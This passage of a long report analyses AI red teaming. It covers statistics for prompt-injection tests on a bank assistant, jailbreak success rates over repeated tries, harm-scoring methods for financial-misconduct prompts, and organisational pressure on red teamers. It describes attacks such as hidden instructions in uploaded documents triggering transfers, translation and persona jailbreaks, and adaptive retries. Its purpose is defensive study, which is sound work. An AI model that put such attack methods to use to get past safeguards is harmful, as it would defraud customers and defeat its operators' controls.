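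The bank's assistant would therefore be in category 4 if customers confirm every transfer, and would need approval from the head of the business unit. Without confirmation, it would be in category 5 and need approval from an independent committee. If the bank removed the transfer feature, the assistant might drop to category 2. This seems a sensible way to allocate scrutiny, because a bank's chatbot is much more dangerous when it can move money.

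NVIDIA then gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, severity and observability. Likelihood runs from 1 to 4. Severity is the sum of two ratings, one for how long the hazard lasts and one for how suddenly it starts. Observability is the sum of ratings for how hard the hazard is to detect and how hard it is to predict.

On one plausible set of ratings, the wrong fee promises score 4 × (1 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 12, because they are frequent but build up gradually. The large transfer fraud scores 1 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 12, because it is very unlikely but sudden and permanent. The scores are equal because "severity" doesn't include the size of the loss. A theft of €50 would score the same as a theft of €50 million if they were equally permanent and sudden.

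Simkin and colleagues wanted to compare very different harms, including some with no obvious price, and they consider relative risk more useful than exact quantities. The bank could use their scale for a first sorting of its risks, but someone still has to estimate how much money each failure could cost.

### What 300 clean tests allow

Suppose the red team uploads 300 documents with hidden instructions, and none leads to a transfer. The team tests the whole assistant, including the document filter and the confirmation screen, as researchers at Scale AI recommend.

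If every trial comes out clean, the team can work out how high the failure rate could still be. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. At a rate of 1%, 300 trials would all come out clean about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). A higher rate would make that less likely, so 1% is called the 95% upper bound. As a rule of thumb, the bound after n clean trials is about 3/n.

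A team can choose a different level of confidence. Simkin and colleagues suggest that 50% may be enough for quick checks during development, when the model changes often, but that published figures need 95% to 99%. For a bound of 1%, the bank would need about 70 clean trials at 50% confidence, 300 at 95% and 460 at 99%.

The same rule applies to results from model developers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios when Anthropic tested its Claude Opus 5 model as an agent in a web browser. The upper bound is about 2.3%, provided the scenarios were independent and resembled the attacks a customer will meet. When Anthropic tested the model without safeguards, 3.70% of attacks succeeded when it reasoned at length before answering and 4.30% when it didn't. A bank that puts the model into its own software therefore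 can't assume it will get the same result as the browser test.

The 3/n rule also fails if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the red team wrote only 30 documents and uploaded each one ten times. If a document that fails once will nearly always fail, the repeats add little information about documents the team hasn't written. For those, the team has closer to 30 trials than 300, so the upper bound is about 10%.

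### An attacker with a hundred tries

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% failure rate as a meaningful risk when the attacker adapts. An attacker who makes 100 independent tries, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much repetition can matter. They gave Llama 2, an older open model, 50 harmful requests in plain words, without any tricks. When they made each request once, none of their three judging methods found a harmful answer. They then made each request 100 times at an ordinary level of randomness, and an AI judge found at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. A cruder check, which counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, found at least one for every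 request.

This fits the arithmetic. The failure rate could still be as high as 6% after 50 tries with no failures, and a rate of only 0.7% gives an even chance of at least one failure in 100 tries.

In other tests, the success rate has risen more slowly than the formula predicts. Anthropic measured attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 while it controlled a computer. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of the same model by the security company Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Gray Swan's later results for Opus 5.

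| Test | Success in one try | Success in many tries | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 controlling a computer, without safeguards or extended thinking | 0.71% | 28.6% after 200 | 76% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the formula can hold for each problem while the average over many problems rises more slowly. In an extreme case, one of the bank's 100 test documents always fools the assistant and the other 99 never do. The success rate is then 1% after one try with each document and still 1% after 100 tries with each. The bank is still exposed, because a criminal who finds the one document that works will keep using it.

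The formula can also underestimate the risk because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A criminal who learns from each failure may do better on the fiftieth try than on the first, and a team that only uploads a fixed set of documents won't discover this.

Even a test with an adaptive attacker can make a model look safer than it is. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking (longer reasoning before it answers) resisted all 200 attempts in the computer test, and Anthropic said it would build stronger attacks. Every percentage it published for 200 attempts is a multiple of one fourteenth, so the test may have covered as few as 14 scenarios. With only 14, the upper bound on the share of scenarios an attacker could break would be about 20%. VentureBeat later reported that attacks on the next model, Opus 4.6, in a graphical interface succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts,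 and 57.1% with safeguards. The same model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment. The later result doesn't prove the earlier one wrong, because the models differ and the attacks may have become stronger. But results can vary this much between models and environments, so the bank should test its own assistant in its own app.

Limiting the number of tries is a defence. If the bank blocks an account after five suspicious uploads, a criminal with a 1% chance per try has about a 5% chance of succeeding before the block. With 20 accounts he would be back to 100 tries, so the bank also needs to notice when many accounts upload similar documents.

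### Measuring how bad an answer is

A success rate counts a vague explanation of money laundering and a working plan for a criminal as one failure each.

Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, proposed a Risk-Adjusted Harm Score in March 2026 to capture the difference. Three AI judges label each answer as a refusal, a safe alternative (a refusal with lawful guidance) or a harmful disclosure (instructions that someone could act on). Each judge also notes whether the answer contains a legal or ethical disclaimer. With the weights that Dimino and colleagues chose, the score for one answer is:

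0.5 × S − 0.5 × H × W × (1 − 0.2 × D) − 0.1 × E

S is the share of judges who call the answer a safe alternative, and H is the share who call it a harmful disclosure. W is the average severity given by the judges who found it harmful, where low counts as 1/3, medium as 2/3 and high as 1. D is the share who found a disclaimer. E measures disagreement and runs from 0, when all three judges choose the same label, to 1, when each chooses a different one. The final score is the average over all answers, and higher is better.

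If all three judges find a highly severe disclosure without a disclaimer, the answer scores −0.5. A disclaimer that all three notice raises the score only to −0.4, which seems right, since a criminal can ignore the warning. The answer scores 0.5 if all three judges agree that it offers a safe alternative, and 0 if they all agree that it is a refusal.

The average can hide serious failures. A model that gives criminals detailed help half the time and safe alternatives the other half scores 0, the same as a model that always refuses, though a bank would not regard the two as equally safe.

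Dimino and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 989 prompts about financial misconduct. They tried each prompt once, then had another AI model rewrite the unsuccessful ones, for up to five rounds in total. With randomness turned off, the first round produced harmful disclosures for 53.3% to 91.7% of prompts, depending on the model. By the fifth round, the range was 80.1% to 99.5%. More randomness generally made the models slightly worse, though Qwen3-8B improved.

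The harm score was most useful when nearly every model had failed. After five rounds, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano had given harmful disclosures for 95.9% of prompts and Qwen3-30B for 80.1%, but their harm scores were almost identical, at −0.266 and −0.271. Attack success rates alone would have made Qwen3-30B look much safer.

Dimino and colleagues also conclude that longer conversations draw out more severe disclosures, but their totals don't establish this. The success rate of attacks on Nemotron rose by 42.6 percentage points over the five rounds, while its score fell by only 0.055. The score would have fallen by about 0.21 if every extra success had been a severe, undisputed answer to a question Nemotron had previously refused, so many of the extra disclosures were probably mild or disputed.

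The experiment has other weaknesses. Dimino and colleagues chose the weights by hand and report no check of the AI judges against human experts. They told the models to act as a former rogue trader who explains financial crime frankly, an instruction no bank would give its customer assistant. None of the models was at the frontier, and none could use tools, so the experiment couldn't include a fraudulent transfer. All three researchers work at Domyn, and one of its models was in the test, though it did not do especially well.

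In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe how Scale AI scores the request and the response separately. Graders judge how harmful the request is before they read the response, so that the response doesn't make the request look more or less malicious than it is. They then judge how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. The two scores together determine whether a finding is rated critical, high or medium. A model can also fail by refusing a legitimate request.

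Suppose one customer asks why the bank held her payment to a builder, and another asks how to get a payment from a stolen card past the fraud check. If the assistant gives both of them the full list of rules that trigger the check, the second answer is a far more serious failure, even though the text is the same. Refusing to tell the first customer anything is also a failure. The Risk-Adjusted Harm Score doesn't measure how harmful a request is, and because its prompts are all meant to be hostile, it can't detect when an assistant refuses honest customers.

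Results from Scale AI suggest caution about applying the findings of Dimino and colleagues to every model. In September 2026, Scale ran 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse on six models. The worst, an open-weight model, gave harmful answers to 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. Scale sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in presenting its method as necessary.

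Both methods help test whether the assistant would aid a criminal, but they don't deal well with a wrong fee promise, because the customer's question is innocent and the answer gives no one the means to do harm. They also leave out how often a failure will happen and what it will cost.

### From test results to yearly losses

To estimate the number of wrong fee promises, the red team asks the assistant 2,000 fee questions taken from customers' past messages. It makes a wrong promise in 10 answers, a rate of 0.5%. If customers ask 200,000 fee questions a year, the bank can expect about 1,000 wrong promises, each costing €200 in refunds and staff time. The expected annual loss is the number of times an event happens in a year multiplied by its average cost, so for wrong fee promises it is €200,000.

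The team can do this because it used questions that customers really ask. However, ten failures are too few for a precise estimate. They are consistent with a true rate of about 0.25% to 0.9%, or 500 to 1,800 wrong promises a year, which would cost €100,000 to €360,000.

The transfer fraud needs a different kind of estimate, since an attack success rate doesn't include how many people will attack. The bank's security staff think a capable group will make a serious attempt about once every five years, and that each attempt would have a 5% chance of succeeding. That gives a 1% chance of a successful attack each year (0.2 × 0.05). If the group steals €5,000 from each of 10,000 businesses, the loss is €50 million, so the expected annual loss is €500,000.

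These sums cover only what the bank pays. A customer who relies on a wrong fee promise and never complains costs the bank nothing, but she has still lost money. The bank should record losses like hers separately, or it will have a financial reason to prefer failures that customers don't notice.

### Two fixes and a limit on losses

The bank could make the assistant copy fees directly from the current price list. This fee fix costs €50,000 a year and removes 80% of the losses from wrong promises. A transfer fix would add the separate confirmation screen and a staff check on unusual payees. It costs €300,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of the large fraud from 1% to 0.4%.

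| Illustrative figures per year | Fee fix | Transfer fix |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the fix | €200,000 | €500,000 |
| Expected loss with the fix | €40,000 | €200,000 |
| Loss avoided | €160,000 | €300,000 |
| Cost | €50,000 | €300,000 |
| Loss avoided per euro spent | €3.20 | €1.00 |

The fee fix has by far the highest return per euro. The transfer fix only breaks even, so a finance director who looked only at return might not fund it.

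But this ranking ignores the size of a single loss, which also distinguished the appliance company's gas accident from its mistakes about returns. If the bank makes a profit of €60 million in a normal year, a €50 million theft would wipe out most of that in a day, and business customers might leave even after the bank had repaid them.

The board can deal with this by setting a loss limit before anyone ranks the fixes. It might accept no more than a 0.5% yearly chance of losing over €20 million in a single event. The transfer fix would bring the fraud risk within that limit by cutting it from 1% to 0.4%. The fee promises are already well within the limit, because even ten times the expected number would cost only €2 million. The transfer fix therefore has to come first, and the bank can rank the other fixes by return per euro.

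The limit determines which fix comes first, but it doesn't justify neglecting the fee fix. Each month without the fee fix costs the bank about €13,000 in avoidable losses, so the savings would cover a full year's cost in less than four months. A bank with €300,000 to spend should buy the transfer fix, then try hard to find another €50,000 for the fee fix.

One weakness of a loss limit is that it makes a yearly chance of 0.49% acceptable and one of 0.51% unacceptable, although no red team could tell them apart. The board should set the limit before it sees the estimates, and someone other than the product's managers should make those estimates.

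### The problem of false precision

A sceptic could object that the arithmetic makes guesses look more precise than they are. The 1% chance of fraud comes from multiplying two subjective estimates. There are too few serious attacks on AI assistants to work out how often they happen, and criminals will change their methods once they meet the new confirmation screen. Once directors see the estimate in a table with two decimal places, they may forget that it is based on opinion.

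Some evidence supports the objection. In their template for a risk analysis, Simkin and colleagues give a disinformation hazard a score of 49, but no combination of ratings in their table produces 49. The nearest possible score is 48. The difference is trivial, but it shows how easily a precise figure can go unchecked, even in a document where they warn readers not to put much weight on exact quantities.

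Nguyen and colleagues found that rough numbers may fail even to put risks in the right order, which is the usual defence of using them. They compared eight methods of attack on three models. Translating requests into less common languages ranked first, with a success rate of 96.0%, when success meant the absence of a refusal phrase, but last, with 2.7%, when an AI judge looked for a specific and convincing answer. Many of the "successes" were harmless. In a sample of 50 answers from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

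The number of tries also mattered. On one model, a method that rewrites requests had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than a method that hides them in stories. After the researchers limited both to five answers and reduced how many separate searches the rewriting method could run, its success rate was 50 points lower. A bank should rank two weaknesses by their success rates only if the team used the same judge and gave both attacks the same number of tries.

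Ranges address the sceptic's objection better than single figures, though not completely. The fee fix would save between €80,000 and €288,000 a year. It costs €50,000, so it is worth buying even if the lowest estimate is correct. The bank can make that decision without agreeing on the exact number of wrong promises.

The security staff might say that a serious attempt at the fraud could come as often as every two years or as rarely as every 20, with a 2% to 6% chance of success. The yearly chance of a successful fraud is then anywhere from 0.1% to 3%, and the transfer fix would save between €30,000 and €900,000. That range is too wide to show whether the fix would pay for itself, which it does only if the yearly chance is above 1%. The staff can usefully discuss whether the chance is that high, and further tests are worth paying for if they could change the answer.

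The fee fix probably saves more per euro spent than the transfer fix. At its central estimate, it saves €3.20 per euro. The transfer fix would match that only if the yearly chance of fraud were 3.2%, just above the top of the estimated range for fraud. But if the fee fix saves only €1.60 per euro, near the bottom of its own range, the transfer fix would save more at any yearly chance of fraud above 1.6%.

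The loss limit is harder to meet. If the transfer fix removes 60% of the risk, the remaining yearly chance is between 0.04% and 1.2%. The central estimate of 0.4% meets the board's limit of 0.5%, but the top of the range doesn't. For a loss this large, the board should judge by the top of the range, because the bank can recover from spending too much on a defence more easily than from losing €50 million.

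Limiting the size of the loss would help more than estimating the chance of an attack more precisely. The bank could cap the total of all transfers that the assistant starts at €2 million a day, and ask customers to make larger payments through the ordinary form. A fraud that went unnoticed for three days could then take no more than €6 million, which is well below the board's €20 million threshold, whether the yearly chance of an attack is 0.1% or 3%. The red team could check the cap directly by trying to exceed it with test accounts.

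## Red team workers in China: why organisations resist findings

The bank's red team might find a way to exceed the €2 million cap on transfers, but that discovery would protect nobody if a manager stopped the test or ignored the report. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) asked people who test generative AI in China how their organisations treat this work, and some described bosses who wanted them to find fewer problems.

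### Seventeen interviews

The researchers recruited 17 people through networks such as LinkedIn and WeChat and by asking participants to suggest colleagues. Five were internal red teamers at technology companies, three were engineers who also did red teaming, and two worked for firms that test other organisations' AI. The rest were five university researchers, a product manager and an outside expert in risk and crisis management. Their work included online shopping, schools, psychological therapy and social media.

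The researchers used the first two interviews to refine their questions. The other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. Two researchers labelled passages in the transcripts, settled disagreements by discussion, and sorted the resulting 266 labels into 31 categories, from which they drew their themes. This is a good way to learn how a problem arises, but it can't show how common the problem is.

The 15 people in the main study had an average age of 26, and more than half had less than a year's red-teaming experience. Two of all 17 participants were women. A junior tester may never hear why a director rejected a finding, and the study included no interviews with directors. The university researchers among them had no product to sell, so their accounts are weaker evidence of what happens inside companies.

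### The order to stop

Eleven participants said testing began after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then, a serious finding can mean an expensive redesign and a missed deadline. Ren and colleagues use the term "organisational resistance" for a company's refusal to make changes its red team has shown to be necessary.

One outsourced tester had worked on weather prediction software. His team broke into the system behind it, paused the sensors linked to the AI and produced false reports of weather disasters, with some entertaining details added. The leaders first thought the reports might be useful for promoting the product on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The tester said the leaders wanted the blue team to win. He also said the flaw was in the system's architecture and the defenders could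 not repair it.

There may have been a good reason to stop the attack. Ren and colleagues don't say whether the sensors were in live use, and if they were, pausing them could have hidden a real storm. That risk would justify stopping, but not leaving the finding unanswered or wanting a particular side to win.

A second outsourced tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day that they should let the blue team win, to avoid trouble later. At another company, a woman who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up described heavy pressure after early results fell short of the standards for Apple's App Store. Apple would decide whether the app met those standards, so at least her company couldn't settle the matter by declaring it good enough.

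The evidence of resistance is weaker than the number of quotations suggests, because the two outsourced testers may have been describing the same project. Both talked about letting the blue team win, mentioned weather systems and described red teams of six, and participants in the study helped to recruit one another.

### Six juniors and seventeen seniors

The second tester gave the example of a government project where six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the blue team. He said the red team came under social pressure throughout internal testing, and that his boss had implied at the start that it shouldn't be too harsh. Another participant's red team consisted of four part-time interns.

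It can be reasonable for the blue team to be larger, because an attacker needs only one way in and the defenders have to find and close them all. The difference in rank is more worrying. An intern who calls a senior engineer's design unsafe may need that engineer's recommendation for a permanent job. If 17 senior people then say the attack is unlikely, the six red team members may agree to call it a minor problem, and the company's leaders will never know that anyone disagreed.

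Testers should therefore write down how serious they think a finding is before they meet the defenders, and the report should keep that rating even if the defenders dispute it. Someone as senior as the head of engineering should present the report.

Ren and colleagues describe red teams as consistently small, but one of their participants belonged to a team of 50 and another to a team of 20 to 30. They also give no general figures for blue teams, so a red team of six against a blue team of 17 can't be assumed to be typical.

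### Testing only what the regulator checks

The second obstacle is minimum compliance, which Ren and colleagues call "organizational mediocracy". The risk expert helped test a chatbot that a government body had developed. He received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use any of them. At a social media company, four testers divided up a similar list to check an AI system that comments on users' posts, and they discussed only the words on the list.

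These tests measure harm poorly. A chatbot could pass while encouraging a teenager to stop eating, as long as it used no forbidden words, or fail for saying "suicide" when giving someone a helpline number. The lists may also serve political ends, since public affairs specialists joined the testing to look for content that conflicted with official ideology.

A woman who worked on AI for an online shopping company said it wouldn't be the least compliant on AI safety, but would try to be "the second least". She said violations were common, so regulators were unlikely to single the company out. She also thought the safest company would give its customers a worse experience.

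This is risky because it depends on how other companies behave. If the worst one fixes its product over a weekend, the second worst becomes the worst without having changed anything. If every company has the same aim, standards will keep falling. Her account covers only one company, and another participant described a better attitude at his. When people testing an AI therapy product showed signs of distress, his company offered to meet them in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up.

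European banks may also do only what the law requires, but testing can be narrow even without a regulator. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse collections of test prompts. Those who reused a collection usually kept its definition of harm and rarely questioned it. Nineteen of the 22 focused on single prompts instead of longer conversations, and none had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. Some chose a familiar collection to compare their results with earlier papers, which is reasonable in research but a poor way for a company to choose its scope.

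Fifteen of these participants were doctoral students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. The interviews therefore can't show whether companies in other countries put the same pressure on their testers.

### Knowing the defenders too well

The third obstacle is inertia, where a red team keeps working but stops looking in new places. One of the university researchers said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in that training, and so fall into the developers' "defense trap" and become less creative. At the appliance company, for example, testers who had watched developers spend a month blocking refund fraud would probably try to get fraudulent refunds, and might never ask the chatbot about gas.

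The risk expert faced a different form of the problem when his manager told the red team to use its imagination and avoid methods already described online. The manager reasoned that the engineers would have fixed those. Nobody should rely on that assumption when a test could check it in minutes. A company can rerun old attacks automatically and leave its testers free to think of new ones.

Several of the Chinese participants both found faults and fixed them. Separating these jobs, as Microsoft does, should reduce inertia, but testers who know nothing about a system can waste weeks on attacks that could never work. A sensible compromise is for testers to attack first without a briefing from the defenders, then study the design and attack again.

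### The burden on testers

Testers may spend hours looking at violent or pornographic material, and they often have to provoke the AI into producing it. Participants told Ren and colleagues that labelling such material was exhausting. Most of the participants' companies offered no formal psychological support. One tester said his company gave some guidance in meetings but left staff responsible for their own mental health. Co-workers supported each other or kept quiet.

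At the shopping company, managers gradually gave the work on AI-generated pornography to women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to resign. Some of the men had moved to other work or left, and one had said the images affected his sex life. If the work was harming the men, the managers had no good reason to expect it to be safe for women.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that there is little research on how red teaming affects the people who do it. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated, labelled or tested content and interviewed 22. It found failures of workplace support, but only nine of the 67 did any red teaming.

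*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that having to play the attacker puts a burden on red teamers that content moderators don't carry. It cites an experiment in which people showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a virtual character, although they knew she wasn't real. But it acknowledges that red teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks. The harm probably depends heavily on the material and the hours.

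Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing actors' methods for stepping out of a disturbing role and talking about it afterwards. Testers could use separate accounts for attacks, discuss in a group how the work felt, and switch between different kinds of project. The company could also employ a current or former red teamer part-time to notice when someone is struggling. These ideas come from other professions, and Pendse and colleagues report no trial of them with red teams, but most are cheap enough to try anyway. A company should also let testers refuse a category of material without giving a reason.

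Looking after testers probably improves the results too. A tester who dreads another hour of playing a suicidal user may end the conversation before the chatbot says anything dangerous.

### Which remedies the interviews support

Ren and colleagues propose three main changes. Their interviews give good evidence of the problems but much less evidence that these changes would solve them.

| Proposal | What participants reported | What nobody has shown |
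|---|---|---|
| Test throughout development | Late findings threatened deadlines and met resistance | That earlier findings meet less resistance |
| Do research with users | Many testers were vague about whom they were protecting | That such research uncovers more serious harms |
| Use automated tools to help findings gain acceptance | 11 of 15 had high hopes for tools but didn't rely on those available | That managers take a tool's results more seriously |

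Earlier testing has the best support. The weather system's flaw was in its architecture, which is much easier to change during design than in a finished product. But Ren and colleagues describe no project that began testing at the design stage, so they can't compare early testing with late testing.

The case for user research is also fairly strong. One tester's company surveyed users and concluded that older people given false information by an AI system were unlikely to trust the technology again. Experts can't always predict how users will react. At the therapy company, psychologists advised on the AI, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when it sent them standard psychological questionnaires, so the company shortened them. Ren and colleagues also want research to include malicious users, and one company had already recruited aggressive users as testers.

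The proposal about tools is the weakest. Participants complained that existing tools were inaccurate or didn't suit their needs, and a manager who sees several false alarms has an excuse to dismiss a real one. Tools could still help by repeating tests. A bad answer is much harder to dismiss as a fluke if a tool gets it 40 times in 1,000 attempts and a person has checked all 40.

### The charge of theatre

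In January 2024, Michael Feffer and four co-authors argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red teaming as a cure for every AI risk "verges on security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They examined six exercises, five by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Public reports often left out how the developers had fixed the problems, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fixes worked.

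They suggested that an internal team may never recommend blocking a release because it has a conflict of interest, while outsiders may recommend it but lack the power to enforce it. The accounts from China fit both suggestions. Testers heard hints from their own bosses, and an outsourced team had to stop when the leaders told it to.

Six releases don't prove that the tests were just for show, since a company can fix a fault and then reasonably go ahead. The cases are also too old to show how developers behave now. Feffer and his co-authors themselves reported that each exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their argument is stronger against companies that cite having run a test as proof of safety.

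A year later, Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledged "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and offered Microsoft's experience as a partial answer. Their most convincing case is the outdated video component, because the developers repaired it. But updating a component is fairly easy, so the case doesn't show what happens when a repair would delay an important product. Majumdar and colleagues also defended red teaming, but only as a small part of a larger toolset, and so conceded much of the original criticism.

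More openness would help settle the argument. Anthropic's researchers released the 38,961 attacks they collected for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). A company that won't publish anything can still check whether its red teaming is only for show, by listing the serious findings from the past year and counting how many changed a product, or delayed or limited a release. If there were 20 and none had any of these effects, the red teaming is only for show.

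### Who can stop a test, and who has to answer

The interviews don't test any particular reporting line, but they show the pressures it has to withstand. The red team should report to someone who won't lose a bonus if the release is late. In a large company this could be the chief risk officer, and the team should also be able to take findings directly to the board. In a small company it may have to be the managing director, even though they also want the sales. Outside testers need a contract that pays them the same whatever they find, and their full report should go to the board as well as to the manager who hired them.

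Anyone involved should be able to stop a test that is endangering people or a live service. Only the executive who approved the test should be able to stop it for any other reason, and they should have to explain the decision in writing. In either case, the report should include everything the team found before the test stopped. Under these rules, the leaders of the weather project could have protected live sensors without hiding the flaw.

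Each finding also needs one named person who has to respond to it. "Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" (Feffer et al.) includes this in its questions for red teams, which cover who is in charge of the repair, how the company will check that it works, and how it will hold people to account. The person should be the manager who can change or withdraw the product. Assigning the finding to "the engineering department" is a bad choice because everyone in it can assume someone else is responsible.

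Recommendations to fix what a red team finds can stay open for years. American military red teams attack computer networks rather than AI, but they also depend on other people to make repairs. *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020), by the US Defense Department's inspector general (DoD OIG), examined whether the department had corrected the weaknesses these teams found. It recommended that US Southern Command, which is responsible for military operations in Latin America, rank its unrepaired weaknesses, act immediately on the most dangerous, and put any it couldn't repair at once into a plan with milestones. In June 2026, more than six years later, DoD OIG still listed this recommendation and three others as open. The listing doesn't show how much the command had done in the meantime.

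A deadline therefore needs a consequence. Suppose the bank's red team finds that hidden text in an invoice can start a transfer. The bank could switch off transfers through the assistant the same day and give the head of payments five working days to choose between repairing the fault, restricting the feature and asking the board to accept the risk. Less serious findings might get 30 days. If the head of payments doesn't reply, the transfers stay off, so the people who want the feature back have a reason to answer the red team.

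## Two government exercises: what moves leaders to prepare for the worst

A manager who has to respond to a red team's finding may have no money to fix it. Governments have the same problem after exercises that show how badly a disaster could go. In June 1997 an American red team attacked the Defense Department's own networks in Eligible Receiver 97, and 18 months later the department had a new unit to defend them. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and it had not acted on most of the lessons when Covid-19 arrived. Neither exercise involved AI, but both times officials had to persuade leaders to prepare for something that hadn't happened yet.

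### Eligible Receiver 97

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, ordered the exercise without warning the defenders. A red team from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the scenario from declassified records and an earlier history. The attackers wanted to force the United States to change its policies towards those countries. They would first attack power grids and emergency phone lines in eight American cities, then the military's telephones, fax machines and computers. Role-players also hijacked a ship, and the script included hostages at satellite tracking stations. A blue team from several agencies had to recommend responses.

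The break-ins to military networks were real. The red team used ordinary equipment and tools from the internet. Its chief targeting officer said the defenders were on the run by the third day, although his side had used only about 30% of what it had prepared. The NSA's director told senators the exercise showed that fewer than 30 people with very little money could do considerable damage to poorly defended systems (Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, *Vulnerabilities of the National Information Infrastructure*, 1998).

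The exercise also revealed a problem that software updates couldn't fix. The defenders couldn't easily tell a crime from a foreign attack, so they didn't know whether the police or the military should respond. According to the official history by JTF-GNO, a later military unit for network defence, nobody was in charge of defending the department's networks.

The military briefed a presidential commission studying threats to critical infrastructure, and officials described the exercise to Congress. In July 1998 Senator Edward Kennedy cited the exercise when he asked for another $8 million for Air Force network security, according to the U.S. Senate's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 1999* (1998).

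### What leaders paid for

The first clear result was a task force with authority over the defence of all the department's networks. The Joint Chiefs decided to create it in July 1998, and it began work on 30 December. Its planned staff was only 24, but the Navy still objected to the powers it would have over units under attack, and to a draft that gave both top posts to the Air Force, according to the National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force Computer Network Defense 20 Years Later* (2019).

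Larger sums took longer to secure. The department asked Congress for $69.9 million to start protecting critical infrastructure. Route Fifty's *Senate kills info warfare funds in DOD spending bill* (1998) reported that the House had approved the money, while Nextgov's *Senate panel obliterates infowar funds* (1998) reported that the House had cut it before the Senate did. The final bill contained none of it. Congress moved $10 million to cybersecurity research instead, according to Nextgov's *Hill demands feds defend IT spending* (1998). Negotiators from both houses agreed that the weaknesses needed urgent attention, but complained of "deficient planning".

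In the same budget round, the administration sought $3.25 billion in emergency money for the Year 2000 bug, which could make computers misread the date. That problem had a fixed deadline, and agencies could list the systems they had to check.

Investment followed the exercise, but more slowly and less completely than the usual story suggests. In January 1999 President Clinton proposed $1.46 billion to defend computers and infrastructure, $400 million more than in his previous budget, according to the White House's *Keeping America Secure for the 21st Century* (1999). But a defence official said that most of the proposal covered work her department had already budgeted for, Nextgov's *DOD sees little new funding to fight cyberterrorism* (1999) reported. By 2001 the department expected to spend at least $6 billion on information security over five years. Yet GAO's *Information Security* (2001)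 found that the programme meant to coordinate this work had never received all the staff it had been promised.

### The teenagers who confirmed the findings

Real attackers may have done more to persuade the Pentagon than the exercise did. In February 1998, as American forces prepared for possible action against Iraq, intruders broke into at least 11 Defense Department systems. Part of their route ran through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, so investigators feared Iraq was responsible. The investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an older one in Israel, according to the National Security Archive (2023).

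The department announced its information security programme in January 1998, and Nextgov's *DOD funds battlefield IT and security* (1998) reported a $500 million request for it early the next month. Officials must have prepared the programme and the request before they knew about the intrusions. But Eligible Receiver may not have caused them either, because a departmental study had already called for better information security in March 1997, three months before the exercise.

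By contrast, the Joint Chiefs approved the task force 13 months after the exercise but only five months after the intrusions. Its first commander, John Campbell, said it grew out of the exercise and that the real attack had reinforced the point, according to Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999). Deputy defence secretary Hamre credited both events in *Statement of The Honorable John J. Hamre* and said the intrusions had shown the need for a standing response team.

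Neither the exercise nor the teenagers' break-in would probably have been enough alone to move leaders to act. The exercise had already shown that nobody was in charge, so when the teenagers broke in, leaders could recognize the same failure. An AI red team can prepare for such a moment by keeping a costed plan for every serious finding that leaders have declined to fund. If a competitor then suffers a similar failure, the team can send leaders the plan the next morning.

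### Exercise Cygnus

Cygnus lasted three days and involved about 950 people from government, the health service and local emergency planning. They had to manage the seventh week of a simulated flu pandemic that could infect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. They worked through what their organisations would do, rather than carrying out attacks as the NSA's red team had, and found gaps in the plans.

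The final report on the exercise judged the country's preparedness "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Peters's article *Lloyd*, in the local government magazine The MJ, reported evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that central government had kept the lessons secret from local government. That was a serious mistake, because councils arrange much of the social care that a pandemic would overwhelm. The government didn't publish the report until October 2020, seven months after Covid-19 restrictions began.

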